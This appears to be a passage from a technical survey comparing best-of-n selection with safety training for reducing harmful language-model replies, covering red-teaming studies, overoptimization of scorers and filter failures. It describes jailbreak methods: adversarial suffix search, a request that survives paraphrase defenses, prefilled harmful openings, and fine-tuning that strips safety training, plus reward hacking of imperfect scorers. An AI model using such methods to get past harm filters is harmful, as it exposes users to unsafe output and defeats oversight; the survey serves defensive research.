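- The selection system drew 16 candidates from the prompted model and showed the worker the two that a preference model scored as least harmful.
- The trained model started as the prompted model and went through reinforcement learning against the same preference model.

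The preference model learned about harm from workers' choices between replies by the 52-billion-parameter prompted model. The team needed many such choices, so it directed 17,739 of the attacks at that model. The selection system received 3,981 attacks across its three sizes, and the trained model received 7,871.

By the workers' ratings, the longer prompt made no discernible difference, and selection was the hardest to attack at every size. The second measure was the preference model's score for the worst reply in each conversation. Selection scored about equally well at all three sizes, while the trained model improved with size and matched selection at 52 billion parameters, so selection's advantage was clearest with the smaller models. Neither method came close to eliminating harm, and both left many conversations with very low scores.

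The equal scores at 52 billion parameters are weak evidence that the two methods are equally safe, because the same preference model selected the candidates, trained the competing model and scored both. If it rated a certain kind of harmful reply favorably, both systems would tend to produce more of that kind, and the scores would not show the problem. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that the trained model should score well by design, and the same applies to best-of-n sampling.

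The workers' ratings don't have this problem, but people disagreed about what counted as a successful attack. Three reviewers reread 500 conversations with the prompted model and 500 with the trained model, both at the largest size. Agreement between the reviewers and the original attacker was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.49 when the team reduced the ratings to success or failure, and to 0.55 without the attacker's rating. The reviewers did not reread any conversations with the selection system, so its first-place ranking depends only on the attackers' ratings.

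Its evasive replies make its first-place ranking harder to interpret. An attacker who gets only evasive replies will probably report failure, and the preference model may well score the conversation as harmless, so evasion helps on both measures. Neither measure shows how much less helpful the model would be to ordinary users.

The team also tested only best-of-16, so the experiment can't show whether four candidates would have been enough or 64 would have been better. Showing two replies made the test harder than real use. If 95% of candidates are harmful and the scorer is perfect, best-of-16 returns a harmful reply 44% of the time, but the top two include at least one harmful reply 81% of the time. The trained model also had to write two acceptable replies per turn, which partly offsets this handicap in the comparison.

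### Later comparisons

DeepMind's Sparrow experiment, also from 2022, relied on human judgments of harm. Glaese and colleagues gave each participant one rule, such as a ban on threats, and asked them to try to get the model to break it and then judge whether it had. The team compared a prompted 70-billion-parameter model, a version fine-tuned on good conversations and a version trained with reinforcement learning, with and without selection.

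The best variant, which combined reinforcement learning with best-of-8, broke the rule in 8% of these conversations. Selection made people like all three versions' replies more, and both kinds of training made the model break rules less often. The comparison with "no selection" is somewhat inexact for the reinforcement-learning version, because even its baseline drew two candidates, one with a web search and one without, and returned the better one.

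The model was no better than before at following the rules against stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, and medical or legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suspect that they collected too little data on these rules, partly to protect the raters, and that web searches turned up convincing support for bad answers. Training and selection used the same learned scorer to detect rule-breaking, so neither would have helped much with a rule whose violations it detected poorly.

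More recent evidence slightly favors training. In the 2026 comparison by Chittepu and colleagues, Safe-RLHF did better than best-of-20, which roughly matched SafeDPO. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) instead compares a new deployment-time defense with three others, all on models that had already been through alignment training. One of these, SmoothLLM, changes random characters in several copies of the prompt, sorts the replies into safe and unsafe, and returns one from the larger group. Such a comparison shows what a defense adds to a trained model, but not whether more training would have given the same benefit.

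### Defining harm and enforcing the definition

A defense can fail because it defines harm incorrectly or because it doesn't enforce a correct definition. In *Red Teaming Language Models* and most other tests, both failures occur together. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) separates them by using a definition that cannot be wrong. A reply is bad if and only if it contains the word "purple".

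Researchers had ChatGPT write 3,552 questions that invite the word "purple", such as what color you get when you mix red and blue. Three 7-billion-parameter models initially avoided the word on 11% to 15% of the test questions. The researchers then trained each model on pairs of replies, one with the word and one without, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from such pairs without a separate scorer. After training, all three models avoided the word on every test question. Asked about red and blue, one replied that the result is "intermediate between the two".

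They also tried reinforcement learning with a perfect scorer, which gave a reply 5 points if it avoided the word and 0 if it didn't. The models trained this way avoided the word on 91% to 100% of the questions.

An automated attack then searched for a string of tokens that could be added to the end of a question to make the model start its reply with "Purple". The search used only ten training questions, but the strings it found worked on almost all the others. The trained models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time.

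Kim and colleagues then continued training with ten such strings added to half of the questions. The retrained models resisted every attack that used ten new strings from the earlier search. When the team ran the search again on the retrained models, the defense's success rate fell to between 0% and 8.7%. The attack did require more computation after training, though. For one model, the search needed a string of 20 tokens and 100 steps before this training, 100 tokens and over 500 steps after the first round, and 300 tokens and 2,300 steps after the second.

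Defenses that alter or check the prompt also did badly. One asked ChatGPT to paraphrase each question, which would normally destroy the attack string, so the attackers added a request to repeat the string word for word after paraphrasing. Each of the three prompt-based defenses kept the word out at most 38% of the time against the best attack on it.

A program that searches the finished reply for "purple" and blocks any match never lets the word through. Kim and colleagues count best-of-n among the methods that enforce a definition on the output, but best-of-n guarantees this result only if the system can abstain when every draw contains the word. Suppose that, under attack, each draw has a 3.5% chance of avoiding the word. Sixteen draws would include a clean reply about 43% of the time, and best-of-16 without abstention would return a reply containing "purple" the other 57%.

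The result doesn't mean that an output filter blocks real harm equally well, because real harm has no perfect definition. Kim and colleagues show how easy it is to confuse real harm with a filter's definition of it. They took a benchmark that uses Perspective API to grade toxicity, and blocked every reply that Perspective API rated toxic. Measured toxicity necessarily fell to zero for all five models, from as much as 92%, because the filter and the grader were the same program. This filter did not hurt performance on a set of ordinary reading questions, but a filter built on the classifier from HarmBench rejected 64% of one model's answers to those questions and cut that model's accuracy score from 51.7 to 16.8.

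A filter with abstention fails only where its scorer is wrong, while a trained model can also fail on replies that its scorer would have judged correctly. This is the strongest argument for keeping a scorer at deployment. It is weaker for today's largest models, because the experiment used small ones and gave the attackers full access to the weights. Anyone with that access to a real model could also run it without the filter.

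### What each method can and cannot do

| Situation | Selection at deployment | Training |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's idea of harm changes | Replace the scorer | Train the model again |
| A prompt gets past the model's refusals | The scorer can still reject the replies | Nothing else stands in the way |
| The model writes only harmful replies to a prompt | Abstaining is the only safe option | The model can learn to write harmless ones |
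| The developer releases the weights | The protection disappears | The protection remains until someone removes it |
| Extra computation per reply | Grows with the number of candidates | None |

*Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that an operator can apply best-of-n as soon as an updated scorer is ready, whereas a trained model needs retraining whenever preferences change. This saves only part of the work, because both methods need the updated scorer first, and an operator who uses a filter also has to choose a new threshold.

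Trained refusals can fail suddenly. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models of 3 to 235 billion parameters with 56 jailbreak techniques and four attacks on the models' written reasoning. One of the four supplies the opening of the reply, so the model continues from there instead of choosing how to begin. This attack multiplied the attack success rate by 3.4 on average, and raised it from 0.6% to 96.5% for Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct. A separate scorer would still score the harmful text that follows, but the system would mostly have to abstain because so few candidates would be harmless.

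Training can make harmless candidates more common. If it lowers the harmful share on a prompt from 0.95 to 0.5, the risk of a harmful response with four candidates and a perfect scorer falls from 81% to 6%. Selection cannot lower the harmful share, however good the scorer is, because it only chooses among the candidates the model has written.

A bad scorer can also do more damage in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n sampling. Best-of-16 can make any reply at most 16 times as likely. Reinforcement learning has no such cap, so if a rare kind of harmful reply happens to score well, training can make it common. In a mild example, Glaese and colleagues trained a version of Sparrow only on what people preferred. People liked its replies much more, but it broke the rules more often.

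A developer who publishes a model's weights can't stop others from drawing a single reply and skipping the scorer. The effects of safety training remain in the published weights, but further training can weaken them. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) studies what happens when users fine-tune a safety-trained model on data that includes harmful examples. With ordinary fine-tuning, the harmful score was 16% after 1,000 user samples and 63% after 2,500. With Vaccine, a method meant to protect models against such attacks, the scores were 5% and 40%, but the models learned the users' intended task less well. Li and colleagues found that later training and distillation (training one model on another's outputs) may also weaken safety, even without harmful data.

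If customers fine-tune a model that the developer still hosts, the developer can keep running the scorer on the customized model's replies, so fine-tuning cannot remove this defense. However, more of the candidates will be harmful, and the scorer may be less accurate on replies in an unfamiliar style.

### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

Best-of-n distillation is meant to give the benefits of selection without the extra computation at deployment. During training, the developer runs best-of-n and teaches the model to write the kind of reply the scorer would select. The deployed model then generates only one reply, without a scorer.

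The simplest version collects winning replies and trains the model to copy them. Gui and colleagues tried this and saw only a marginal improvement. Their own method, BoNBoN, also learns from the losers. For each prompt, the base model writes eight replies, and the software keeps the best and the worst. One part of the training makes the best reply more likely. The other pushes the two apart by the amount that best-of-n would. Averaged over many pairs, best-of-n multiplies the best reply's odds against the worst by a factor whose logarithm is

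$$(n-1)\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac{1}{k}$$

For n = 8 this is about 18. Because theory fixes the number, the developer does not have to tune it.

Copying the best replies and pushing the best and worst replies apart each correct a fault in the other. Copying alone makes poor use of the data. Pushing pairs apart alone can make both replies less likely, as long as the worst reply's probability falls further. Gui and colleagues found that the lost probability tended to go to very long replies.

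The BoNBoN paper trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to imitate best-of-n selection, using Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues. The trained model won about 85% of comparisons with the base model, close to the 89% that theory gives for best-of-8. Other training methods with similar win rates changed the replies more, and in some cases nearly doubled their length. The same general preference model ranked the training replies and judged the results, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to imitate selection but doesn't measure how much less harmful it becomes.

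*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) treats distillation as a kind of reinforcement learning. The reward is the logarithm of a reply's percentile $u$, which makes best-of-n exactly a tilted policy with $\beta = 1/(n-1)$. Moving from the 1st percentile to the median raises this reward by 3.9, while moving from the median to the top raises it by only 0.7. The reward therefore mainly encourages avoiding bad replies, which seems a sensible priority for harm. Sessa and colleagues also conjecture that the method is less prone to reward hacking than ordinary reinforcement learning, because the reward depends only on a reply's rank and doesn't increase further for an extreme score.

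BOND works in small steps to imitate a large n with little compute. Applying best-of-2 to a model that already behaves like best-of-2 gives best-of-4, and ten such steps give best-of-1,024. The practical version, J-BOND, compares the model in training with an anchor, a copy of it that lags slightly behind. For each prompt, J-BOND draws one reply from the model and two from the anchor. The model learns to copy the better of the anchor's two replies, and receives a penalty of $\log 16$ if its own reply scores worse than both. J-BOND uses $\log 16$ so that the average penalty for a median reply ($u = 0.5$) matches the reward above. Such a reply loses to both others a quarter of the time, so its average penalty is $\log 16/4 = \log 2$.

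Most of the evidence for BOND concerns summaries and general conversation. Google used J-BOND on its Gemma 1.1 models, and the 7-billion-parameter version beat Mistral 7B v0.2 on safety. But those two models differ in many ways besides this training step, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of distillation.

*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) compares best-of-n sampling with a model distilled from it. In experiments on summarization and controlled generation (steering text towards a chosen property), best-of-n was the most effective method. The distilled model came closest to it and beat standard reinforcement learning, while using 1/n of the compute needed to run best-of-n.

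Even a perfectly distilled model would match best-of-n only on prompts like those in training. On a new jailbreak, best-of-n draws new candidates and scores them, while the distilled model writes one reply based on what it learned in training, like the models that learned to avoid "purple". An operator who distills a harm filter into a model and then turns the filter off loses the part of the defense that didn't depend on foreseeing the attack.

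### Training a model for the selection step

Ordinary training tries to make a single reply as good as possible, which is the wrong goal if the system will draw several replies and choose among them. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) works out what the goal should be when an operator returns the best of n replies, and when an attacker draws n replies and keeps the worst, which the paper calls worst-of-n.

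The method has three steps. The first converts each reply's score into a percentile $u$ by comparing it with the scores of 100 replies that the base model wrote to the same prompt. The second transforms the percentile to suit how people will use the model. For example, $e^{10u}$ works well for best-of-4, and $-e^{-10u}$ works well for worst-of-4. The third trains the model with ordinary reinforcement learning on the transformed score.

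The two transformations reward almost opposite improvements. Under $e^{10u}$, improving a reply from the 90th percentile to the top adds almost 100 times as much reward as improving one from the 10th percentile to the median. Avoiding the worst replies adds little reward, since selection would discard them anyway. Under $-e^{-10u}$, nearly all the reward comes from eliminating the worst replies, because the attacker will keep those.

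In the harmlessness experiment, Balashankar and colleagues tested the case of an attacker who samples several replies and keeps the worst. They trained a PaLM-2 model on Anthropic's harmlessness data and compared its worst reply out of several with the base model's. The new method's win rate was up to 5% higher than the best existing method's. A version without the special transformation also did better than BOND and BoNBoN when each model generated a single reply. A larger preference model evaluated the results. Its judgments of harmlessness matched human ones 77% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other on such tasks.

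For best-of-n, the team measured gains of up to 3% in helpfulness and up to 8% in summary quality. It is less clear whether the same approach would reduce harm under best-of-n. One reason for caution is that a model trained with $e^{10u}$ relies on the scorer to remove its bad replies. If the scorer fails on some prompt, or if someone runs the model without it, those replies reach the user. For a safety system, it seems more prudent to train against the worst case and then add selection, although this gives up some of the benefit of specialized training.

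Percentile scores may also reduce harm scorers' tendency to reward refusals. Balashankar and colleagues added "Sorry, I can't help you with that" to the start of the preferred replies in the harmlessness training data, so that a scorer could learn to rely on the phrase. When they tested the scorers on pairs with the phrase on the non-preferred reply, calibrated scorers kept more of their accuracy than uncalibrated ones.

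A system can also use both, training the model first and then selecting among its responses, as in Sparrow. If training lowers the share of harmful responses to a prompt from 50% to 10%, the hypothetical filter with 5% error rates lowers it further, to about 0.6%. The filter alone would lower it to 5%.

That calculation assumes that the filter is as accurate on the trained model's replies as it was before. If training used the same scorer, the filter is probably less accurate, because training favors the harmful replies that the scorer fails to recognize. The arithmetic behind BOND implies that a model that perfectly imitates best-of-16, and is then sampled with best-of-16 using the same scorer, behaves like best-of-256 on the original model. A harmful reply that the scorer misses could then become up to 256 times as likely as it was originally, instead of 16 times. An operator who uses both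 methods should therefore select replies with a scorer that was not used in training.

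## How optimizing an imperfect score fails as n grows

Adding a candidate never lowers the winner's proxy score, but it can lower the winner's true score. Researchers call it overoptimization when selection on a proxy score is so strong that the true score levels off or falls. Almost all measurements of overoptimization concern general preference scorers, so higher scores again mean better replies.

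### The winner's curse

Suppose 16 candidates are equally good and the scorer rates each with a small random error. Best-of-n selects the candidate with the most favorable error, so the winner's score is too high even though the scorer is right on average. This effect is called the "winner's curse", after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the item's value.

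When candidates also differ in quality, the winner is usually both good and lucky. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for a simple case. Let a reply's proxy score $s$ be its true score $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, both with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and a mean of zero. The expected true score is then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

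If the scorer's errors vary as much as the true scores do, a reply that scores 3 has a true score of 1.5 on average, and the other 1.5 is error. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the same split for systems that score several proposed changes and keep the best one.

Another calculation in that paper implies that a cutoff has this problem even with a single candidate. If a reply's true score is one point below the cutoff, it passes only when the scorer's error is above one point. If the scorer's errors average zero with a standard deviation of one point, the average error when the reply passes is 1.53 points.

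*Valuing Winners* (2026), which concerns choosing the best treatment in a randomized experiment, separates the overestimate of the winner's value from the regret, which is how much better the best option would have been than the chosen one. Regret depends only on which option wins, so a scorer that rated every reply 5 points too high would cause no regret in best-of-n sampling. But the overestimate matters when someone treats the winner's score as a measurement. An operator who reports the average harm score of the returned replies will make the system look safer than it is, and the exaggeration grows with n.

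### Random errors and systematic errors

With independent, normally distributed errors, a higher proxy score always means a higher expected true score, so more candidates keep helping, though less and less. The result is different if the scorer is badly wrong about a particular kind of reply. Suppose that one reply in 1,000 has some feature that the scorer greatly overrates, such as an unusual format. These replies have a true score of −2, but they always outscore ordinary replies. For the ordinary replies, true scores and errors both have a standard deviation of 1. The numbers are invented, and the results follow from them:

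| Candidates | Proxy score of the winner, random errors only | True score of the winner, random errors only | Chance that an overrated reply wins | True score of the winner, including overrated replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.00 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.4% | 0.72 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.6% | 1.20 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 6.2% | 1.43 |
| 256 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 22.6% | 1.10 |
| 1,024 | 4.59 | 2.30 | 64.1% | −0.46 |

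The true score keeps rising with n if the scorer makes only random errors. If the scorer also overrates certain replies, the true score peaks near n = 70, and by n = 1,024 the system does worse than if it had drawn a single reply. A test on typical replies would barely detect this fault, because it affects only 0.1% of them.

Both cases are examples of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues suggest how a preference model might acquire a systematic error. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit. Selection then favors answers much longer than any in that data, even though the extra length no longer helps.

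### Heavy-tailed errors

Even purely random errors can ruin selection if extreme ones are common enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Financial returns are a standard example, while normal distributions have light tails.

How much a high proxy score indicates about quality depends on the tail of the error distribution. Suppose a reply has a proxy score of 10 and its true score comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the error has the same distribution, a true score of 5 with an error of 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as a true score of 0 with an error of 10, so the reply is probably excellent even though its proxy score is too high. If instead the probability density of a large error falls only with the cube of its size, the even split is over 30,000 times less likely than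 a true score of 0 with an error of 10, so the highest proxy scores indicate large errors and almost nothing about quality.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results for a system that accepts only replies whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, which resembles best-of-n with a large n. If the errors are independent of the true scores and have sufficiently heavier tails, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true score back to that of the base model. If the errors have light enough tails and true scores have no upper limit, the average true score grows without limit.

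The team then tested two open preference models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. It used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one to score 16,000 replies from a Llama chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. A search for token sequences with extremely high scores also found little to exploit. Returning the best sequence 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of about 13. Best-of-n sampling would need about 1.7 million candidates to reach that divergence. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed but don't prove it, because the tests measured scores rather than errors.

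Even if the scorer's errors have light tails, selection may not improve the true score when the errors depend on that score. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the scorer is right on average at every level of quality, but makes large random errors on ordinary replies and none on very good or very bad ones. Because these errors can exceed any true advantage, nearly all of the very highest scores belong to ordinary replies, and strict selection gains nothing. They suspect that a dependence like this explains why other researchers have seen the true score fall even though the preference models they tested had light tails.

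One recommendation for reinforcement learning is to limit or rescale the score where this does not distort the goal. Rescaling that keeps replies in the same order does not change which one best-of-n sampling selects. A harm classifier's scores lie between 0 and 1, so its errors cannot be heavy-tailed, but best-of-n sampling would still select a harmful reply scored 0.0001 over a harmless one scored 0.0002.

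### The OpenAI experiment

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made the best-known measurement of overoptimization. Tracking the true score with human judges would have taken far too many judgments, so the team used a gold scorer, a preference model with 6 billion parameters whose scores counted as the truth for the experiment. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies to a broad range of instructions, always preferring the reply it scored higher. The team held back 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train the proxy scorers, which were smaller preference models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

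In the main experiments, a version of GPT-3 with 1.2 billion parameters wrote the candidates. A proxy scorer picked the winner, and the gold scorer then measured its true quality. The team shifted the scores so that the base model averaged zero and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

The average gold score rose at first and later fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, which for best-of-n sampling is $\sqrt{\log n - (n-1)/n}$. The curve

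$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

fit the average gold score of the winners, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy scorer. The team chose this formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000. It then drew 60,000 candidates per prompt, and the formula also predicted those results well, which is much stronger evidence than a good fit to existing data.

The two terms roughly match the two kinds of error. With independent normal errors, the winner's true score grows almost in proportion to $d$, like the third column of the table above, so $\alpha d$ describes a steady gain reduced by noise. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the $\beta d^2$ term to selection picking replies unlike those the proxy scorer was trained on.

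Results for single prompts are much messier than the average. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a proxy scorer with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge" out of 10 candidates. With 100 candidates it picked an answer about tornadoes, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 and lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. With 30,000 it picked an answer about potholes, and the gold scorer was evidently wrong too, because it scored this answer 0.55, higher than the sponge. This kind of experiment measures only where the proxy differs from the gold scorer, so it misses any mistakes they share.

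### A worked curve

Take $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, which are illustrative values, not measured ones. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2.5$ with a height of $\alpha^2/4\beta = 1.25$. A $d$ of 2.5 means a KL divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 candidates. The last column shows what happens if $\beta$ is twice as large:

| Candidates | Gain with β = 0.2 | Gain with β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
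| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| 64 | 1.15 | 0.51 |
| 1,400 | 1.25 | 0.00 |
| 60,000 | 1.16 | −0.84 |

With $\beta = 0.2$, overoptimization is hardly a practical concern. Sampling 64 candidates gives 92% of the maximum gain, and sampling 60,000 still gives close to the maximum. Doubling $\beta$ to 0.4 only halves the maximum gain, but it lowers the number of candidates at which the gain peaks from about 1,400 to about 12. An operator who set n = 1,400 assuming $\beta = 0.2$ would gain nothing over a single reply if $\beta$ were actually 0.4.

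### Scorer size, training data and reinforcement learning

Larger proxy scorers did better at every stage. As their size grew, $\beta$ fell smoothly, so the gold score reached a higher peak and dropped less afterwards.

More training data helped too, but only above a minimum. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy scorers of every size were barely better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped considerably, but training four times on the same 2,000 did not. Larger scorers did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to pass this minimum, although Gao and colleagues mention that other internal results at OpenAI contradicted this.

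The size of the base model had little effect on overoptimization. The gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. The larger model started with better replies and gained less from selection. These results are mildly reassuring for an operator who upgrades the base model and keeps the scorer, though the team tested only two sizes.

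Reinforcement learning against the same proxy scorers followed a slightly different curve, $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$. It took a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to produce both the improvement and the later decline. That doesn't make reinforcement learning safer, because training can change a model in many ways that add to the KL divergence without affecting either score. The two methods looked much more alike when compared at the same proxy score, though reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores and reached a higher peak gold score.

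Adding a KL penalty to training did not improve the gold score the model could reach at a given KL divergence. The penalty worked about as well as stopping training early, though this may depend on the training settings.

### What more training data can buy

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one, based on a deliberately simple model. Suppose the scorer has learned from $M$ comparisons between pairs of replies. Those comparisons involve at most $2M$ different replies, and in the model they give no information about any others. If a share $p$ of all possible replies suits a given prompt, the comparisons cover at most about $2pM$ replies that suit it. Even a scorer that used the data perfectly could do no better than find the best of those.

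If true scores are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $m$ replies scores about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above average. Limiting the KL divergence to $K$ also limits the gain, to $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Together, these give

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The gain can therefore grow with the KL divergence only up to a limit set by the amount of data. Beyond that limit, further selection doesn't increase the gain and may reduce it. The bound also holds when the labels are noisy.

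In the experiments, the gold scorer was a preference model with 70 billion parameters, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The training data came from 1,000 prompts with 300 pairs of replies each. The team varied $M$ from 600 to 300,000 by changing how many of these prompts it used. It then drew 8,192 candidates for each of 128 new prompts and found the n at which the average gold score was highest.

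This peak gain grew roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$, plus a constant. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation and one using $\log M$ explained 99.0%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Formulas using $\sqrt{M}$ and $M$ fit much worse, at 80% and 57%. When added noise flipped about a third of the labels, $\log M$ fit slightly better for the smallest proxy. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit significantly better than $\log M$.

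Returns diminish quickly under either formula. If $\sqrt{\log M}$ continued to hold, going from 300,000 to 3 million comparisons would add only about 30% as much as the previous 500-fold increase did. With $\log M$, it would add 37%. The search also stopped at 8,192 candidates, so it would understate the peak for any scorer that was still improving at that point.

### Choosing n

Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL divergence of about $\log(pM)$, which makes the number of candidates roughly proportional to $pM$, the number of relevant comparisons. This rule gives little practical guidance on how many candidates to use. With 300,000 comparisons and $p = 1\%$ (an invented value, since the real one is unknown), it allows about 8,000 candidates. But their proof that a well-designed dataset supports continued gains extends only to a KL divergence of about $\log(p\sqrt{2M})$, or about 20 candidates.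 The rule is better understood as a reason to use fewer candidates when the scorer has seen little relevant data.

An operator can measure the curve instead. It isn't necessary to draw new candidates for each n. Suppose the operator draws a pool of $m$ replies to a prompt and sorts them from the lowest proxy score to the highest. If $t_j$ is the true score of reply $j$ in this order, the average true score of best-of-n over all possible sets of n replies from the pool is

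$$\sum_{j=n}^{m} \frac{\binom{j-1}{n-1}}{\binom{m}{n}}\, t_j$$

Reply $j$ is selected when the other $n-1$ candidates all rank below it, and the fraction is how often that happens. Both scaling studies used an estimator of this kind. It becomes less reliable as n approaches the size of the pool, because the result then depends on a few replies per prompt.

The proxy score keeps rising with n after the true score has started to fall, so it can't be used to find where the true score peaks. The true scores have to come from people or from a scorer that wasn't used to select the responses.

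Extending a curve measured at small n is also risky. *Whether or Where?* (2026) describes two scorers whose curves are practically identical at every tested n. With enough candidates, one finds the best possible reply, while the other does no better than a single draw. OpenAI's formula did predict results at 60,000 candidates from those at 1,000, but the test covered only one family of scorers and one kind of prompt. It is safer not to deploy a larger n than one has tested.

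Random variation can also produce an apparent peak. In its own experiments, *Whether or Where?* counts a drop as real only if the difference between the peak and the result at 512 candidates stays above zero after correction for testing many values of n.

When the curve is uncertain, a small n is usually better. In the worked example, using 16 candidates instead of the best number loses 0.26 when $\beta = 0.2$ and almost nothing when $\beta = 0.4$. Using 1,400 loses nothing when $\beta = 0.2$ and the entire gain when $\beta = 0.4$.

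### Do harm scorers follow the same curve?

Both scaling studies used general preference scorers and ordinary instructions, and measured average quality. A safety system has to prevent rare, severe failures, and an average can hide them. In the example with the overrated replies, average quality is highest near n = 70. At that n, an overrated reply reaches the user 6.8% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a single draw. If those replies were dangerous, an operator who chose n for the best average would make dangerous replies nearly 70 times as common.

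Harm scores probably peak at a smaller n than quality scores. An answer can nearly always be a little better, but once the candidates include a completely harmless reply, safety cannot improve further. More candidates then only add chances for a harmful reply to get an undeservedly good score. Attackers can make this worse by looking for prompts that often produce such replies. Gao and colleagues did not test deliberate manipulation of the scorer and warn that their formulas may not hold if it occurs.

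But harm scorers tend to favor refusals, which may help here, since heavy selection then makes the system less helpful without making it more dangerous. This would not help with replies that open with a refusal and then comply, which the HaloGuard team's classifier sometimes missed.

Few studies have measured this directly, and most cover only a small range of n. Across the detoxification methods that Welbl and colleagues tested, average human ratings of toxicity largely fell along with the automatic score, with no sign of a reversal. But their filter drew at most four candidates, and they doubted that lowering the score further would keep reducing toxicity.

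*Saffron-1* reports the most relevant results, from a best-of-n baseline tested against an attack that supplies the opening of a harmful reply. Selection by Llama Guard cut the attack success rate from 89.7% to 58.2% on one set of harmful prompts and from 66.0% to 28.5% on another. On a subset of the first set, more computation lowered the rate further, from around 50% at 90 trillion operations to around 40% at 190 trillion.

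The paper's own method searches over partial replies, using a scorer trained to imitate Llama Guard. Like best-of-n, it selects for a learned harm score. The attack success rate against it fell every time the search width doubled, from 82.7% at a width of 1 to 33.6% at a width of 64. If overoptimization occurs with these scorers, it was not strong enough to outweigh the benefits of wider search up to that width.

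The continuations were at most 32 tokens long, though, so a reply that turned harmful later would have counted as safe. The result also depends on how independent the judge of harm was from Llama Guard, because a judge that makes the same errors would miss the harmful replies that overoptimization produces. Ji and colleagues graded their 500-candidate results with the same cost model that selected the replies, so those results cannot reveal harmful replies that the model scores as safe.

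Wachi and colleagues used a separate classifier to judge up to 256 candidates per prompt. Harm rose with n for one scorer and fell for another. But these scorers ranked replies by helpfulness after a harm filter, so the experiment provides little evidence about ranking by harm score.

The evidence therefore supports using a harm scorer to choose among a few candidates, and perhaps a few dozen. Theory and evidence from general preference scorers suggest that the benefit eventually reverses, but nobody has measured where the reversal would begin for a harm scorer.

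An operator could measure the severe failure rate at every n from 1 to 64 with a manageable number of human judgments. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 prompts without a single failure. With 64 candidates each, that comes to 192,000 replies, but people would only need to judge the replies that scored higher than every earlier candidate for the same prompt. On average, fewer than five of the 64 do, so about 14,000 judgments would cover the winner at every n.

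## How unsafe replies that pass a filter can win the ranking

Ranking by harm score alone tends to return refusals, so an operator may prefer to use the harm score only as a filter and return the most helpful-scoring candidate that passes. But some unsafe replies will pass the filter, and they may get higher helpfulness scores than the safe ones. Wachi and colleagues named this failure safety hacking, and in August 2026 they worked out how likely it is and measured it with a real language model.

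### Contamination and amplification

Safety hacking happens when the filter passes an unsafe reply and the ranking then puts that reply on top. The contamination among passed replies sets the filter floor, which is the chance of returning an unsafe reply if the system picks a passed reply at random. If unsafe replies tend to get the highest helpfulness scores, ranking raises the risk above this floor, which is called amplification. Ranking can also lower the risk below the floor if the highest scores go to safe replies.

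In the wasp nest example, the reply about petrol had the highest helpfulness score, and only the filter kept it from the user. If the harm scorer had given it 0.05 instead of 0.60, it would have passed the 0.1 cutoff and won the ranking.

### Why the highest helpfulness scores decide the outcome

Pick any helpfulness score $t$. Let $S(t)$ be the probability that a single draw is safe, passes the filter and scores above $t$, and let $U(t)$ be the same probability for an unsafe draw. If at least one unsafe passed candidate scores above $t$ and no safe one does, an unsafe reply must win. This gives a lower bound:

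$$P(\text{unsafe reply wins}) \ \ge\ (1-S(t))^n - (1-S(t)-U(t))^n$$

The first term is the probability that no safe passed candidate scores above $t$. The second removes the cases in which no unsafe one does either. In the reverse situation a safe reply must win, which gives an upper bound:

$$P(\text{unsafe reply wins}) \ \le\ 1 - (1-U(t))^n + (1-S(t)-U(t))^n$$

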